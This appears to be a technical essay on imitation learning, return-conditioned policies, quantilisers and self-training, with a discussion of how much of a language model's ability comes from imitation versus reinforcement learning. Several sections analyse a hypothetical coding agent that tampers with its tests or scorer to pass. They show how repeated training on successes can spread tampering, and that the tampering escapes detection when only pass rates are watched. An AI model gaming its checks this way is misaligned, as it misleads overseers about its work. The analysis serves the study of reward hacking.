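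The second option is to keep a **top fraction**. A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the base policy's actions by score and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it chooses the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes. Since restricting the choice to a fraction q of the base policy's probability can multiply the chance of any action by at most 1/q, every cost function C that is never negative satisfies

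$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[C] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,C(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[C]$$

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of a base policy's actions has an expected harm at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This holds even if nobody has specified the harm, so it covers harms that the designers never thought of. The bound is only useful if the base policy is already fairly safe. If the base policy deletes a user's files in 0.1% of attempts, a quantiliser that samples from the top tenth might do so in 1%.

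**Exponential weighting** keeps every attempt and samples it with a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(score):

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}$$

This is the policy that maximises expected score minus KL divergence from the base policy. To prove it, take the logarithm of the definition and rearrange it to get R(τ) = log π\*(τ) − log π₀(τ) + log Z. For any policy π, it follows that

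$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[R - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\right] + \log Z = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the expression is largest when π equals π\*. If the designers multiply the KL penalty by β, then by the same argument the weights become exp(R/β).

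Imitation alone can produce the same behaviour as reward-maximising training with a KL penalty. A return-conditioned policy does this if the system draws each target score with probability proportional to the score's frequency in the record multiplied by exp(score). This equivalence does not settle how well such a penalty prevents reward hacking in practice.

In the example with ten tests, the three approaches lead to very different amounts of tampering:

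| Request | Attempts that tamper |
|---|---|
| Fixed target of 5 | 0% |
| Fixed target of 10 | 100% |
| Top tenth | 1% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 13% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.5 | 96% |

Exponential weighting depends on how far apart the scores are. Giving two points for each test instead of one has the same effect as halving β, and raises tampering from 13% to 96%. The quantiliser uses only the ranking, so the change doesn't affect it.

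### How tampering spreads over repeated rounds

Now suppose that the agent trains repeatedly on its own successes, with pass/fail scores. It starts by tampering in 0.1% of attempts, and tampering always passes. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time. All the tampering attempts enter the training record, but only four in ten of the honest ones do, so each round multiplies the odds of tampering by 1/0.4 = 2.5. After k rounds the odds are

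$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times 2.5^k$$

| Rounds of training | Attempts that tamper | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 40.4% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 42.3% | 38.5% |
| 6 | 19.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| 8 | 60.4% | 76.3% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 94.3% | 3.8% |

In round eight, half of all attempts pass by tampering. Tampering's share grows almost fortyfold in the first four rounds, but the pass rate rises by only about two percentage points. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see little sign of a problem at first, and then what looked like rapid progress.

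Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, derived a general formula for repeated rounds. When a single action decides the outcome and action a succeeds with probability p(a), it reduces to

$$\pi_k(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,p(a)^k = \pi_0(a)\,e^{\,k\log p(a)}$$

This is exponential weighting again, with log p(a) as the score and β = 1/k. After k rounds of perfect cloning, the agent's policy maximises expected log p(a) minus 1/k times the KL divergence from the base policy. Each additional round weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy, and in this sense repeated imitation gradually turns into optimisation.

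Brun and Sun proved that, under fairly general conditions and even for tasks with many steps, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. An action with zero probability stays at zero, but a neural network that computes its probabilities in the usual way never assigns exactly zero. Convergence is faster when the best action has a larger advantage over the others. In the tampering example, their formula guarantees a pass rate within one percentage point of the maximum after 13 rounds. In Russo's example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, it would take about 230 rounds for the policy to choose the better action 99% of the time.

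Stricter selection speeds this up. If tampering always gets the highest score and developers keep only the top tenth of attempts, its share rises from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and 100% in three rounds. The quantiliser's bound still holds in each round, but only relative to the policy from the round before. After k rounds, expected harm can be up to (1/q)^k times that of the original policy, which is 1,000 times after three rounds with q = 0.1. If the ranking of attempts stays the same, three rounds of keeping the top tenth are equivalent to sampling once from the top thousandth of the original policy's attempts.

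These calculations assume that the agent clones the record perfectly and that its honest work never improves. But training on correct programs should make the agent a better programmer. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, each round would multiply the odds of tampering by only 1.25. The calculations also assume that nobody detects the tampering. At a 40% honest pass rate, tampering's share of attempts would shrink if the developers' checks removed more than 60% of the tampering attempts from each record.

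Another safeguard is to keep training on some of the original data. If half the examples in every round were unfiltered attempts by the original policy, tampering would level off at about 17%.

### Ten rounds of self-training in practice

Real training copies its data imperfectly, and repeated imitation can break down before it optimises anything. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to clean up files. An attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5% of the disposable files, left the protected files alone and kept the system usable.

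In each round, the model attempted the task until it had produced about 1,000 training examples from successful attempts. Ng and Dodgson then added a fresh set of weights to the original model and trained those weights on the examples from up to three of the most recent rounds, plus 500 fixed examples. They compared four training objectives over ten rounds, testing each with three different starting datasets.

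Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every recorded token equal weight. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's weight by the probability the model currently gives it, so surprising tokens have less influence. A token with a probability of 10%, for example, gets a tenth of the weight it would have under SFT. Two further versions add a KL penalty, called an anchor, for moving away from the original model. Zhu and colleagues proposed combining the weighting with the anchor, a method called Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), because DFT tended to drift. With 10,000 medical training examples, DFT left a model 2.2 points worse than before training, while ASFT improved it by 10.7 points.

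| Objective | Average success at round 6 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2% | Every run stopped between rounds 6 and 8 |
| SFT with anchor | 3.0% | Every run stopped between rounds 6 and 8 |
| DFT | 22.2% | One run stopped at round 6; the other two averaged 40.8% at round 10 |
| ASFT | 61.5% | Every run finished, averaging 92.3% at round 10 |

The ASFT runs finished with success rates between 84.5% and 100%. The SFT runs stopped because the models no longer produced enough successes to train on, even though they had trained only on verified successes and the fixed examples. Perfect cloning can't lower the success rate, so the decline must come from something the theory leaves out, such as small samples or imperfect training. Ng and Dodgson did not isolate the cause. In earlier work with a similar procedure, which collected 4,500 examples a round, SFT improved the model.

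The failed runs still collected useful data. When Ng and Dodgson used ASFT to train new models on the data behind the round-6 DFT models, average success rose from 22.2% to 66.8%. Switching from SFT to ASFT at round 3 led to 92% success by round 10. A model can therefore be weak even when its training data is useful, and the choice of loss can determine whether repeated imitation improves a policy or destroys it. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task.

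On the same data, ASFT succeeded more often than anchored SFT (61.5% against 38.5%) but removed a smaller share of the disposable files (18.2% against 26.3%). Success required removing only 5% of these files, so selection did not directly favour attempts that removed more.

Some runs also lost most of their variety. In one run that switched from DFT to ASFT, successes rose from 80 to 187 out of 200 in a single round, while the number of different final scripts fell from 190 to 22. Probability weighting may contribute to this loss of variety. If training on a single repeated choice ran to completion with this weighting and no anchor, it would put all the probability on the most common recorded action. It would therefore eliminate tampering that was rare among the successes, but make tampering universal once it was the most common way to pass.

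## Why can copying high scores lead to bad decisions?

A high score can come from good choices, luck or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A system that copies high-scoring attempts can therefore learn to repeat risky choices that succeeded only through luck.

### Good choices and good luck

Suppose an agent chooses between two options. Option A scores 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 1. Option B always scores 5. The record contains each option equally often, so its average score is 3.

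Every attempt that scored 10 chose A, so a return-conditioned policy will always choose A if the user asks for 10. It will average 1, which is worse than the policy that produced the recorded attempts. Cloning the top 5% of attempts gives the same result.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy for a requested score g is

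$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where π₀ is the policy that made the record. The fraction compares how often g follows action a with how often it follows situation s overall. For option A and a request for 10, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1. It favours actions that are likely to produce the requested score, whatever they produce the rest of the time.

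Weighting the attempts by their scores works better here. Attempts at A have an average weight of 1 and attempts at B have a weight of 5, so the new policy chooses A one time in six and averages 4.33. Each further round divides the odds of choosing A by five.

| Method | How often it chooses A | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50% | 3.00 |
| Asking for 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Weighting each attempt by exp(score) | 94% | 1.25 |
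| Weighting each attempt by its score | 17% | 4.33 |
| Comparing the options' average scores | 0% | 5.00 |

Exponential weighting does badly because a win at A gets about 150 times the weight of an attempt at B. The earlier derivation assumed that the policy controls the whole trajectory, but here chance decides part of it. If the weights used each option's average score instead, the policy would choose A only 2% of the time.

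This is consistent with Russo's proof that perfectly cloning successes cannot lower the success rate. If success means scoring 10, choosing A raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. But the chance of scoring 10 is a poor substitute for the average score. Russo warns that using a threshold to turn a graded score into success or failure can speed up improvement but misalign it with the true objective.

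Copying high-scoring attempts can lead to bad decisions when something outside the agent's control affects the result. An imitator can copy the actions in a lucky attempt but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". A language model that writes an answer without using tools doesn't face this randomness, because each token it chooses is added to the text, but a coding agent does if its tests are unreliable or a web service sometimes fails. Lucky guesses can also be a problem for a language model, because copying a correct guess on one question may teach it to guess on others.

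### Why more data does not help

An action can precede a high score in some attempts and still have a poor average result, so copying high-scoring attempts can lead to bad decisions even with unlimited data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated this with a small gambling problem. One action always paid 1. Another paid 1 half the time but averaged −2.5 overall. A third was also a losing gamble. The record contained all three equally often, so a third of the attempts that scored 1 came from the second action. A policy given a target score of 1 therefore chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many attempts it learns from.

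The same was true in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Return conditioning did no better with all 5 million steps of recorded play than with 5% of them.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's score with the average score of similar attempts. It has three stages:

1. **Group the attempts.** One network assigns each attempt to a group, while a second uses the group label to help predict what the environment will do next. Training pushes the first network to make its labels useless for this prediction, so that they carry no information about luck. The labels must also help to predict the agent's actions, or the network could put every attempt in the same group.
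2. **Average the scores.** Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. **Train the policy.** The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In the example with two options, ESPER would ideally label every attempt at A with 1 and every attempt at B with 5. No attempt would be labelled 10, and the user could ask for 5 and get B.

The maximum average score in both of these tests was 1:

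| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER also had the highest score in Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, 0.99. The paper gives conflicting figures for return conditioning on the same task, 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another.

Paster and colleagues proved that return conditioning can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an attempt achieved it gives no information about the environment's random behaviour. Their method, ESPER, needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment to separate the effects of luck from those of the agent's choices, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

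More data also doesn't fix a problem with hindsight relabelling, which treats an attempt at one goal as an example of how to achieve whatever it produced. Suppose users ask a coding agent equally often for a fast program and for a short one. Rewriting the program makes it fast 60% of the time and short 40% of the time, while trimming it makes it fast 40% of the time and short 60% of the time. The agent already rewrites when asked for a fast program and trims when asked for a short one, so it succeeds 60% of the time.

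Relabelling pools all the attempts. Of the fast programs, 60% came from rewriting and 40% from trimming, so the new policy rewrites only 60% of the time when a user asks for speed. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) identified this pooling problem in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. In their example, one round of imitation lowered returns by about 13%, and they proved that further rounds can keep making a policy worse. The problem disappears when all the attempts pursue one goal and are weighted by reward.

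### When return conditioning finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning works well under three conditions:

- **Near determinism:** the same action in the same situation almost always has the same result.
- **Coverage:** from every starting situation, the recorded behaviour sometimes achieves the requested return.
- **Consistency:** after each step, the system subtracts the reward it received from the request, as the Decision Transformer does.

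If G is the average requested return and J the average return that the policy achieves, then

$$G - J \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here ε is the largest chance of an unexpected result at any step, α is the smallest chance, across all starting situations, that the recorded behaviour achieves the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. If nothing is random, the user asks for the best achievable return, and the record covers that return, then the policy is optimal. Someone therefore has to know what that return is.

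The guarantee weakens quickly when results are uncertain. Suppose a task has ten steps and 1% of the recorded attempts reach the requested score. If one step in 100,000 has an unexpected result, the policy falls short by at most about 0.1 points out of 10. If one step in 1,000 does, the bound is larger than the maximum score of 10, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Copying high scores can lead to bad decisions when outcomes are even slightly random. In one example, one action always scores 0.99, while the other scores 1 in one attempt out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. A policy given a target score of 1 always chooses the second action, because only that action ever scores 1, and averages 0.01.

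Choosing a better request does not always help. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the record, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so requesting success makes the policy choose each action half the time. The policy then succeeds 50% of the time, which is much better than the 18% success rate in the record but well below the 90% it would achieve by always choosing the good action.

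These guarantees also assume unlimited data. Even without randomness in the environment, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing between two rooms. Each correct action earns 1 point in the first room and half a point in the second, and after a wrong action the agent earns no more points. In the recorded data, the agent acts correctly 10% of the time in the first room and 50% in the second.

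The first room is better for an agent that always acts correctly, but the recorded attempts make the second look like the better way to get most scores. Collecting three points takes three correct actions in the first room, a 1 in 1,000 chance, and six in the second, a 1 in 64 chance. The policy chooses the first room only when asked for a score higher than the second room allows. In a 20-step task, at most one recorded attempt in ten billion scores that high.

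### Joining the good parts of different attempts

*Stitching* means joining the good part of one attempt to the good part of another. Suppose some of the coding agent's recorded attempts start from a vague bug report. The agent finds the faulty function in half of these, but it writes a bad fix in all of them and scores 0. The other attempts start from a report that names the function, and the agent writes a correct fix and scores 1. The best response to a vague report is to find the function and then write the correct fix, but the agent never did both in a recorded attempt.

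The training data for return conditioning contains no attempt that started from a vague report and scored 1. The successful search for the function has the same label as the failed searches, because the later mistake reduced that attempt's score to 0.

Value-based methods learn to estimate the future score from each situation, and they can find the combined plan. They use the equations

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

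where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next situation. The correct fix scores 1, so the situation in which the agent has found the function has a value of 1. The search that leads there therefore also has a value of 1, even though every recorded attempt that included it failed. Working backwards like this from later situations to earlier ones is *dynamic programming*. The equations also average over chance, so they would value option A at 1 and option B at 5.

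This works only if the method recognises that both kinds of attempt reached the same situation. The Decision Transformer also takes the preceding steps as input, and these differ between the two. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a point had to move around a wall to a goal. A return-conditioned network that was given only the current situation did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added attempts that went the wrong way, the simpler network failed too, because it had been following the most common recorded behaviour, which no longer led towards the goal.

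*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares methods that learn from fixed records of simulated robots. Across nine running and hopping datasets, the Decision Transformer scored a total of 685, and implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, scored 689. But in a medium-sized maze, where a good route may have to combine several recorded ones, the Decision Transformer scored 4.3 and implicit Q-learning scored 71.2.

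Value-based methods have weaknesses too, because training them with neural networks can be unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods they tested when learning to manipulate a pen with a simulated hand from only 25 human demonstrations.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) first uses dynamic programming to estimate each action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation. It then trains a transformer to predict actions from their advantages instead of from returns. These labels average out luck, and a good step in a failed attempt can still get a high one. The method can also use fragments of attempts, whereas return-to-go labels can't be calculated without knowing how the attempt ended.

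Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, achieve some stitching without dynamic programming. At every step, their system asks for the best return recorded from the current situation. In the coding example, it would first ask for 0, the best score recorded from a vague report, and would find the function half the time. Once it had found the function, it would ask for 1 and write the correct fix. Chen and colleagues' route-finding model may have joined pieces of different walks for a similar reason, since it estimated the remaining distance from each point.

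Liu and colleagues proved that a version of their method that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. In practice, their one-step method raised the Decision Transformer's total score on the nine robot datasets from 673 to 688, while a transformer that used learned values scored 808.

Systems with explicit safety limits can have the same problem. In *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-Based Constraints*, Wang and Zhou (2025) note that a transformer designed to balance reward against safety often cannot stitch together good parts of different recorded attempts either, so they relabel its data with learned values. Luck can mislead these systems too. If a dangerous shortcut causes harm one time in ten, about nine out of ten recorded attempts at it will look safe.

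### The cost of judging only whole attempts

When an attempt gets only a single score at the end, the learner has to work out which steps earned it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much extra data this requires when the learner has only a fixed record of past attempts. Their results apply to every learning method, including value-based ones.

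In some tasks, each of H steps contributes to a total score, but the record includes only the total. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed to find a policy within a given distance of the best one grows in proportion to H⁴. When the record includes the score for each step, the known minimum grows only as H³. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by 1,000. The difference remains even when the environment is deterministic and there are only two actions.

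A learner needs many more attempts if an attempt counts only when every step succeeds. A failed attempt then does not show which step went wrong, and the number needed can double with each additional step. For a task with 30 steps, Ren and Xie's bound implies that a learner may need about 268 million attempts to get within 12.5 percentage points of the best success rate.

These are worst cases. A coding agent usually starts from a policy that already gets most steps right, and error messages help locate its mistakes. But when the training data records only whether the whole attempt passed or failed, cloning gives the same credit to necessary steps, useless steps and risky steps that happened to do no harm.

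### Asking for scores outside the data

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) hoped that a policy trained on mediocre attempts would generalise to higher returns when a user asked for them. Liu and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the data. They requested returns 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's.

| Data | Request at 70% | Request at 90% | Request at 110% |
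|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, partly trained agent | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Hopping robot, partly trained agent and expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |

With expert attempts in the data, higher requests produced better results. Without them, asking for more made the running robot worse.

Yang and Zhang requested a wide range of scores and measured how closely the achieved scores matched them. The Decision Transformer missed by an average of 21.4 points, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Two transformers that used value estimates scored higher but missed by more than 30 points, because they tended towards high returns whatever the user requested.

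The proposed method, Q-Align DT, reduced the average error to 9.0 and scored 85.6 in the medium-sized maze. During training, it changes the requested return slightly and uses a learned value function to compare the resulting actions. It penalises the network if the higher request leads to the action with the lower estimated value.

This solution brings back direct optimisation. Yang and Zhang proved that, under idealised conditions, the policy approaches one that picks the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. Requesting an impossibly high return then amounts to maximising the estimate, including any errors in it.

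Without a rule for scores that never occur in the data, the formula for return conditioning divides zero by zero and gives no answer for them. A neural network still produces an action, which depends on how it has generalised from other scores. The user is in effect asking the network to infer what would explain the requested score. If a coding agent has a suite of ten tests and the user asks for twelve passes, only a scoring error or tampering could explain that result. Ten passes on a task where no recorded attempt passed more than six could result from excellent programming, but also from an unreliable test or cheating.

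Luck is the easiest of these explanations to detect, because a policy that has learned to gamble will usually score less than the user requested. A policy that has learned to tamper may achieve exactly the requested score, so comparing requested and achieved scores will not reveal the tampering.

The remedies for luck can make tampering more likely. Suppose we add option C to the two-option example. C alters the scorer and always gets 10, and the record contains all three options equally often. A policy conditioned on an individual score of 10 chooses C 91% of the time and A 9% of the time. If the labels show average scores instead, only C has a label of 10, so the policy always chooses C.

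The robot benchmarks do not show how often a language model would cheat when asked for an unusually high score. Developers can reduce the risk by requesting scores that honest attempts have already achieved. They can also inspect the highest-scoring attempts in the record to see how they got their scores, but they cannot do this for a score higher than any in the record.

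## Can an imitator do better than the behaviour it learned from?

An imitator can outperform everyone it learned from by averaging out their mistakes or by combining what each did best. It is much less clear whether imitation can produce an idea that appears nowhere in the data. For language models, that question is part of a wider dispute about how much of their ability comes from imitation.

### Averaging out mistakes

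Suppose many weak chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A perfect imitator of these players also finds the best move 40% of the time. But the best move is the most common one, so an imitator that always picks its most probable move is right every time.

Engineers control this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The system raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

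$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the best move to 73%, and 0.25 raises it to 98%.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real chess games. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating and never received the rules or the ratings. The researchers then measured each model's strength against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

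The low temperature was essential. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of its demonstrators' behaviour, so its average score can't be higher than the best demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues proved this assuming that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the example in any situation. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. It raised the expected chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by over five points in some positions.

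A majority vote fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a low-temperature imitator falls into it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves less random error to remove. They describe the whole effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

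### Combining what different people do well

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways for an imitator to beat its sources. The first is learning from specialists. If doctors write mostly about medicine and lawyers mostly about law, a model that imitates both can answer questions across both fields better than any single author. The second is generalisation, or learning to combine knowledge from different experts, which requires training data that is varied enough and includes examples of such combinations.

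Scores can help an imitator pick out the best parts of past behaviour. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. A policy that learned to copy only the correct action at each step would complete it every time. Chen and colleagues' route-finding model did something similar when it built short routes out of random walks, though every step it used had appeared in those walks.

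Neither averaging nor selection explains how a system could acquire a skill that none of its demonstrators had. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this "skill discovery" and excludes it from its framework.

### Human games and self-play in Go

Computer Go separates these possibilities unusually well. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 began with a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. Google DeepMind then improved it through self-play and added tree search. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that surprised expert commentators and helped it win. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen that move about one time in 10,000. A low-temperature imitator of human players would not have played it, but AlphaGo did because its search predicted a good result.

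AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with random play and trained its network to imitate the moves that its own tree search selected, much as in expert iteration. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) also describes a similar network trained on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

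The comparison shows the limits of imitating people, but not of imitation in general, because AlphaGo Zero's network also learned its moves by imitation. It imitated a search that was always somewhat stronger than the network itself. Go suits this method because a program can easily play millions of practice games and the rules determine the winner exactly.

### Where does a language model's ability come from?

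Most language models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that most of their ability still comes from imitation. He accepts that reinforcement learning makes the models much more useful, but gives three main reasons for his view.

The first reason concerns information. During pre-training, a model receives the right answer for every token it predicts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this supplies about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the training. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail score supplies at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

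$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and only 0.08 bits at 99%. An attempt can take 10,000 tokens for a hard mathematics problem and perhaps a million for a long programming task. Per token, reinforcement learning therefore supplies at least 30,000 times less information in the first case and 3 million times less in the second. Byrnes estimates that even if it used half of all training computation, it might provide only 0.01% of the information.

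Byrnes also looks at how much each training stage changes a model's chance of success. In an invented example, a network with random weights would solve a problem once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Imitation raises its success rate to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation has doubled the probability about 322 times and reinforcement learning about 10 times.

The third reason is that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable. Scoring the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its intermediate steps in ordinary language. If reinforcement learning had reshaped the model thoroughly, Byrnes would expect the reasoning to look more like random tokens. This is weaker evidence than the other two reasons, because ordinary language may be an efficient way to reason. The computation that produces a model's answer could also change a great deal while its written steps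 stay readable.

Critics reply that some bits matter far more than others. A model can learn thousands of facts about small towns without getting better at anything its users care about, but a small change in how it chooses between lines of reasoning could affect everything it does. The Oxford essay concedes a similar point, that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is. It also notes that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that scoring partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning.

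Another reply is that companies use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, which they could move to pre-training if that were more valuable. This suggests that an extra hour of either is worth about the same. Byrnes largely agrees, because a jump from 0.1% to 90% can turn a useless system into a valuable one. But the way companies divide their computation shows only what an extra hour of training is worth now, not which stage produced the abilities that the extra hour builds on.

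The Oxford essay suggests that imitation and direct optimisation have different strengths, which fits both sides of the argument. Pre-training taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, while reinforcement learning can make them highly skilled at the tasks it trains them on.

### What reinforcement learning adds

One way to test Byrnes's view is to ask whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more reliably. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

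Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

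Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts falls from over 99% to 50%.

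A model given many attempts could reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning.

ProRL (NVIDIA, 2025) disputed the idea that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its starting point. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time on a wide range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the starting model never solved. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with ProRL, compared the starting and trained models question by question, often with thousands of attempts at each question.

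| Type of puzzle | Attempts per question | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Across all the benchmarks, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a few kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring task, the first version still did better than the starting model however many attempts the researchers allowed. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model solves in practice, but in these tests the losses outnumbered the gains.

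In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, imitation preserved more of the variety in a mathematics model's answers than reinforcement learning did. They trained copies of the model on the same problems, one by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and another by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning copy solved more of the Minerva problems when given one attempt at each (40.8% against 36.0%), but the imitator solved more when given 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

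Some of the starting models in these experiments had learned by imitating other models rather than people. ProRL began with a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training, called distillation, raised a model's success rate no matter how many attempts it was given, whereas reinforcement learning did not. Byrnes counts distillation from such models as reinforcement learning when assessing where abilities come from.

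It is also hard to say what counts as a new ability. If a solution needs 20 correct steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. Raising the success rate of each step to 95% lets the model solve the problem 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call this a new way of solving the problem, because the starting model already knew every step. But for a user, the model can now solve a problem it could not solve before.

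These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly involved tasks with short, self-contained answers. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities they did not see.

### Why a simple score can beat a larger set of examples

Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when it adds no outside information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) showed this with models that summarise online posts. The data were pairs of summaries, each labelled with the one people preferred.

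*Offline* training used these pairs directly, making the preferred summaries more likely and the others less likely. This resembles cloning, except that it also uses the rejected examples. *Online* training used the same pairs to build a reward model, which scores summaries. The language model then wrote 25 new summaries of each post, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both methods used the same algorithm. In the main comparison, they also started from the same model and took the same number of training steps.

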